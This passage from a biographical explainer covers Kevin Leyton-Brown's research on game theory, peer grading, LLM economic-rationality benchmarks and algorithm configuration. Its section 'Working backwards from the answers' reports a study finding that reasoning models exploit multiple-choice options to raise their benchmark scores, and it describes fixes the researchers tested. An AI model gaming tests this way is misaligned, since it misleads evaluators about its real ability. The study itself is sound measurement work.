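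The book starts with agents that share a goal and only need to divide up the work, then moves to agents that compete, with chapters on game theory, learning, voting and auctions. It ends with the logic of what agents know and believe. Shoham and Leyton-Brown wrote it for graduate students and advanced undergraduates, and they warn that it is not a practical guide to building agent software. Some of their students wrote parts of it, including Albert Jiang, who wrote the section proving that Nash equilibria exist. The publisher let them put a free copy online. They also wrote a shorter introduction, *Essentials of Game Theory*.

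Shoham, Leyton-Brown and the Stanford economist Matthew Jackson have reached far more people by teaching game theory on Coursera, a website for university courses. The first version was free and drew more than 130,000 registrants, according to UBC Computer Science's *Kevin Leyton-Brown's MOOC Attracts 130,000 Registrants* (2013), which made it the largest Coursera course involving a Canadian university. There are now two courses, and Leyton-Brown's CV lists over 1.15 million registrations. Registering requires no commitment, so the number who finished must be much smaller, but the audience is still very large for a mathematical subject.

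He has won a Killam Teaching Prize at UBC and has also done research on teaching. He helped create Mechanical TA, a program that manages peer grading, in which students mark one another's work. Universities around the world use it, according to CIFAR's *Kevin Leyton-Brown*.

Peer grading is difficult because some students mark carelessly. If three classmates give an essay 8, 8 and 2 out of 10, the average is 6, even when the third student barely read it. Leyton-Brown, his doctoral student Hedayat Zarkoob and two colleagues addressed this problem in *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* (2023). Their method estimates the true grades and each marker's reliability together, so a mark counts for less if the student's other marks have been unreliable. It also accounts for students who save effort by giving marks close to the class average.

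Ten people have completed doctorates with him, three of them in 2024, and he supervises six graduate students. His former students, among them Lin Xu, Frank Hutter, Jiang and Neil Newman, did a large share of the research described earlier. Hutter, the first to finish, became a professor at the University of Freiburg in Germany and a leading figure in automated machine learning. James Wright, whose doctorate was about how people actually behave in games, joined the University of Alberta. Jiang went to Trinity University in Texas and Baharak Rastegari to the University of Southampton in England.

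## What is he working on now?

Leyton-Brown now mainly studies the economic reasoning of large language models (LLMs), how to predict the way people play games, and a new way of scoring algorithms. LLMs are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to generate text, and developers increasingly build software agents around them. He started working on LLMs through AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that Yoav Shoham co-founded and that Leyton-Brown still advises.

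One early result from AI21 addressed factual errors by language models. Developers had tried connecting models to a searchable collection of documents, but most methods required altering and retraining the model. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine et al., 2023) showed that a much simpler method works without changing the model. The program uses the last 32 tokens (words or parts of words) as a search query, pastes the best-matching passage in front of the text, and searches again every four tokens. With this method, a model with 6.7 billion parameters predicted text as well as one from the same family with 66 billion. Smaller models typically gained as much as they would have from being two or three times larger, though the largest LLaMA model in the study improved only slightly. Ori Ram and Yoav Levine wrote the paper with Itay Dalmedigos, Dor Muhlgay, Amnon Shashua,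 Leyton-Brown and Shoham.

### Do language models make good economic decisions?

Anyone who lets an LLM buy or negotiate for them needs to know whether it makes good decisions. Economic rationality means meeting economists' standards for such decisions, including consistent preferences and correct use of probabilities. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides it into 64 elements, each narrow enough to test. Leyton-Brown wrote the paper with his graduate students Narun Raman and Taylor Lundy, and with Samuel Amouyal, Levine and Moshe Tennenholtz.

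The elements start with arithmetic and probability. They go on to individual decisions, such as abandoning a failing project regardless of how much has been spent on it, then to games against others and choices on behalf of a group. Many build on simpler ones. If a model passes a hard element but fails the easier ones beneath it, the team suspects that it might fail the hard one too if the questions were reworded.

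One element is choosing the option with the highest expected utility. An easy question might offer two jobs, one paying $70,000 for certain and the other paying either $100,000 or $50,000 with equal probability. The second would be the correct answer because it pays $75,000 on average. Raman and colleagues accept that a cautious person could sensibly take the first job. They score answers as if each extra dollar were worth the same because this makes the results easy to interpret, though they don't think the assumption is right in every situation.

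For 49 of the elements, they wrote templates by hand, varied the subject and difficulty, and had GPT-4 Turbo generate 24,500 multiple-choice questions. They checked a tenth of these and judged 98.54% valid. A model's scores make up a report card, and users decide which elements, subjects and difficulty levels count. Someone who wants a model to stand in for human subjects can score it higher for sharing human biases.

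The team tested 14 models. Those with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with excellent results up to grade 5 on a 13-grade scale of difficulty and decent ones up to grade 7. From grade 9, where it had to find the best reply to an opponent's move, it did no better than guessing. It had also written the questions, which might have given it an advantage.

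STEER is mostly about situations where people must anticipate one another. People in large markets often don't have to, because a small farm choosing between wheat and corn, for example, can take prices as given. *STEER-ME* (2025), by Raman, Lundy, Thiago Amin, the economist Jesse Perla and Leyton-Brown, covers this part of economics with 58 more elements, including how much a firm should produce and how a tax affects welfare.

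They also wanted to prevent models from scoring well just because the questions had appeared in their training data. Their program has an LLM rewrite each handwritten template for new subjects and points of view, then fills in fresh numbers, so it can always produce new questions. Scores did not change when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions instead of GPT-4o, which eases the worry that a model has an advantage on questions it wrote itself.

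Of 27 models, OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first on every element. Most other large models did badly on at least a few. Some solved an easier problem than the one in the question, and models often worked backwards from the answer choices. Even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently miscalculated deadweight loss, the value lost when something such as a tax prevents worthwhile trades.

### Working backwards from the answers

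In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured how much LLMs gain on multiple-choice tests by exploiting the answer options. For example, a student who can't do algebra can still solve 3*x* + 5 = 20 by trying each of the options 3, 4, 5 and 6 until one works. The researchers tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, showing them the question with its options, the question alone, or the options alone.

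A model that sees options should do somewhat better just by guessing, so they subtracted that advantage. If *A*₁ is its accuracy with *k* options and *A*₂ its accuracy without them, exploitation is

*E* = (*A*₁ − 1/*k*) − *A*₂(*k* − 1)/*k*.

Say a model answers 60% of questions correctly without seeing the options. With four options, guessing on the other 40% would bring it to 70%. If it scores 90%, *E* is 0.20, or 20 extra correct answers per hundred questions.

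Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they were given the options before reasoning. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right without options, so it cannot have gained that much. The gap was generally widest for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Choosing the option closest to their own wrong answer explained only about 23% of the cases where reasoning models went from wrong to right with the options. Strict marking of the answers given without options may explain some of the rest.

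One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 13 points above chance when shown only the answer options, without the question. Raman and colleagues then replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", and made that the right answer a quarter of the time in four-option tests. When models saw only the options, this change cut the reasoning models' lead over other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. Using more and harder wrong answers was less effective. Reasoning models exploited a benchmark with ten difficult options more easily than other models exploited its four-option predecessor.

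Multiple choice is easy to mark, and they don't conclude that people should abandon it. It still predicted a model's performance on open questions reasonably well if the model did all its reasoning before it saw the options. They recommend showing the options only after the model has finished reasoning, and writing questions that make sense without them. They also acknowledge research showing that multiple choice can lower scores, an effect they did not study. STEER and STEER-ME are multiple-choice tests, so some of their scores are probably too high.

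### What newer models do

All the models in these three studies are now outdated. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including several from 2026, on 38 standard games. The models behaved much more alike in competition and coordination than in cooperation, and came close to game theory's predictions in tasks such as auctions where bidding honestly is the best strategy. That is a large advance on GPT-4 Turbo, which did no better than chance on STEER's best-reply questions.

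In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting therefore earns a player more points whatever the other does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, compared with about 37% for people in one-round versions. In the last of ten rounds, when nobody could retaliate, Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro always defected.

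Opus 4.6 would score lower for this on a test that counted only the model's own points, though many users might prefer it as an agent. Affonso also found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models, and warned that an upgrade could change an agent's behaviour without notice. But the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the fall may be due as much to size as to generation.

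### Predicting how people play

Behavioural game theory is the study of how people actually play games. In his talk *Modeling Human Play in Games*, Leyton-Brown (2016) used the example of a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all pick 0. According to Affonso, people typically start at around 37. Random guesses average 50, so someone who expects them should pick 33, and someone who expects 33 should pick 22. Most people seem to stop after one or two steps of this reasoning.

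The same kind of reasoning matters in the game below, an example from *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior* (Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016). Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 10 | 3, 5 | 18, 8 |
| Middle | 5, 3 | 20, 20 | 0, 25 |
| Bottom | 8, 18 | 25, 0 | 15, 15 |

Bottom gives the row player more than Middle whatever the column player does, so a rational row player rules out Middle. The column player rules out Centre for the same reason. Top then beats Bottom in both remaining columns, and the only equilibrium is Top and Left, where each player gets 10. But a row player who expects a random opponent will choose Bottom, which gives 16 on average, against 10.3 for Top and 8.3 for Middle. A row player hoping for 20 each will choose Middle.

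People also make mistakes, especially when the stakes are small. Many models therefore make the probability of an action proportional to exp(λ*u*), where *u* is its expected payoff and λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. Against a random opponent in this game, the player chooses Bottom 49% of the time if λ is 0.1 and 93% of the time if λ is 0.5.

The best models combined this formula with levels of reasoning. Level-0 players don't think about what others will do, and players at each higher level respond to those below. The higher levels therefore depend on what level 0 does, which researchers used to specify by hand, for instance by assuming that people choose the action with the largest possible payoff. Hartford and colleagues instead trained a neural network, later called GameNet, to learn it from experiments. They designed the network to handle payoff tables of any size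 and to ignore the order of the rows and columns. It predicted people's choices significantly better than the best earlier model, which relied on features experts had chosen.

However, nobody could be sure what GameNet's level 0 represented. In *ElementaryNet* (2025), Greg d'Eon, Hala Murad, Leyton-Brown and James Wright proved that this supposedly unreflective part could reason strategically, by working out which action offered the opponent the largest possible payoff and then responding to that action.

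They use a formal definition from earlier work by Wright and Leyton-Brown. A model of behaviour is non-strategic if it can't be written, using the exponential formula above, as a response to any prediction of the opponent's play that meets one condition. The prediction must make an action the most likely one whenever that action beats all the others by a wide enough margin.

Their replacement, ElementaryNet, meets this definition because it discards information. A strategic player needs the opponent's payoffs to predict what the opponent will do, and his own to choose a reply. ElementaryNet first reduces the two payoffs in each cell to one number, such as their sum. In the game above, Top–Right (18, 8) and Bottom–Left (8, 18) both become 26, so a network given only the sums can't determine which player does better in each. Other networks are given only one player's payoffs, or the difference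 between the two. ElementaryNet averages the networks' predictions but doesn't share information between them.

D'Eon and colleagues tested ElementaryNet on 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 studies, and repeated the training 250 times with different games held back. On its own, ElementaryNet did worse than a model with just two parameters. With one level of strategic players added, it did about as well as GameNet. So predicting these choices well requires strategic reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't have to be in level 0. A version limited to four simple combinations of the payoffs did about as well as one that could learn its own. Adding second and third levels made the predictions substantially worse, possibly because the model began fitting quirks of the training games. The networks that turn the reduced payoffs into predictions are still hard to interpret.

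Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* that models of human play may not suit LLMs. They compared how 411 people and four LLMs played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs with predictable habits. The strongest LLMs won more often than people. They then had an AI system search for short programs that imitated each kind of player. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed model of its opponent than the best one for people. The researchers caution that a program can predict choices well without working the way the player does. They also disclose that during the study they all worked at Google, which makes Gemini.

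### What is a faster answer worth?

In his earlier work on algorithm configuration, Leyton-Brown looked for the settings that gave a program the lowest average running time. He now thinks this is usually the wrong goal. In *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022) give an example with 100 problems. Algorithm A solves 99 of them in a second each and is still running on the last after ten days. Algorithm B spends ten days on every problem and solves none. Almost anyone would choose A. Yet if A's last problem would take 100 years and B was about to finish all 100, B would have the lower average, at just over ten days compared with a year for A.

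Devon Graham, Leyton-Brown and Tim Roughgarden propose scoring each run of an algorithm by its utility, a number that falls from 1 for an instant answer towards 0 for one that comes too late. An answer in an hour has a utility of 0.7 if you would be equally happy with a 70% chance of an instant answer and a 30% chance of never getting one. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet six conditions must rank algorithms by average utility. Four of the conditions are close to those in the standard theory of rational choice. The two new ones are that a faster run is at least as good as a slower one, and that solving the problem in time is better than failing to.

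Measuring utility instead of average time also shortens testing. Even after many quick runs, a program's next run could be long enough to ruin its average time, so guaranteeing a low average requires very long tests. A late answer, however late, has little utility. If every test stops at a time when an answer is worth 0.05, and 90% of runs finish before then, stopping early can distort the estimated utility by at most 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) uses this to provide the first nontrivial method of finding high-utility settings with a guarantee. The method does as many short runs as it can before trying longer ones.

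Methods for choosing an algorithm's settings that come with guarantees had generally been less practical than SMAC, a popular tool Leyton-Brown helped create, which offers none. In *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025) closed most of that gap by improving a procedure called COUP. At any moment, COUP can report how far its chosen settings might fall short of the best it has sampled, and how likely another random draw is to beat them all. The improved version also uses its results to choose which settings to try next, as SMAC does.

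Graham, Eros Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown compared SMAC and COUP on 80 combinations of SAT solver and problem set, with four days for each. The final utilities were within 10% of each other in 71 cases. SMAC won by more than that in five and COUP in four. The researchers lean towards recommending methods with guarantees, such as COUP, for practical use. But they used only one utility function, and in some cases COUP could not prove much about its choice in the time allowed. They plan wider tests before drawing a firm conclusion.

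They also admit that users may not know their own utility function, and suggest checking whether the choice of function matters. They do this with the 2023 SAT competition, which allowed 5,000 seconds per problem. Under the same scoring rule, the winner would still have won with any limit above roughly 1,000 seconds, but the fourth-placed solver would have won with much shorter limits. Someone unsure of their deadline might do better with the fourth-placed solver, because it is never far behind, while the winner can be.

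### Policy and public positions

Leyton-Brown co-chairs the AI Insights for Policymakers Program and is one of its core experts. He says the program advises Canadian policymakers through office hours, roundtables and "policy red-teaming" (looking for weaknesses in a policy). He has also worked on a paper about AI adoption in Canada for the think tank C.D. Howe Institute, and co-authored a 2025 paper on how malicious AI swarms, groups of AI agents that act together, could endanger democracy.

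His industry work is closer to his research on markets. Besides AI21, he advises Auctionomics, OneChronos and AnyLog. According to his University of British Columbia biography, he believes that "we have both a moral obligation and a historical opportunity" to use AI to help underserved communities, particularly in developing countries. Kudu, the Ugandan produce market he co-founded, is his most direct attempt to do so.
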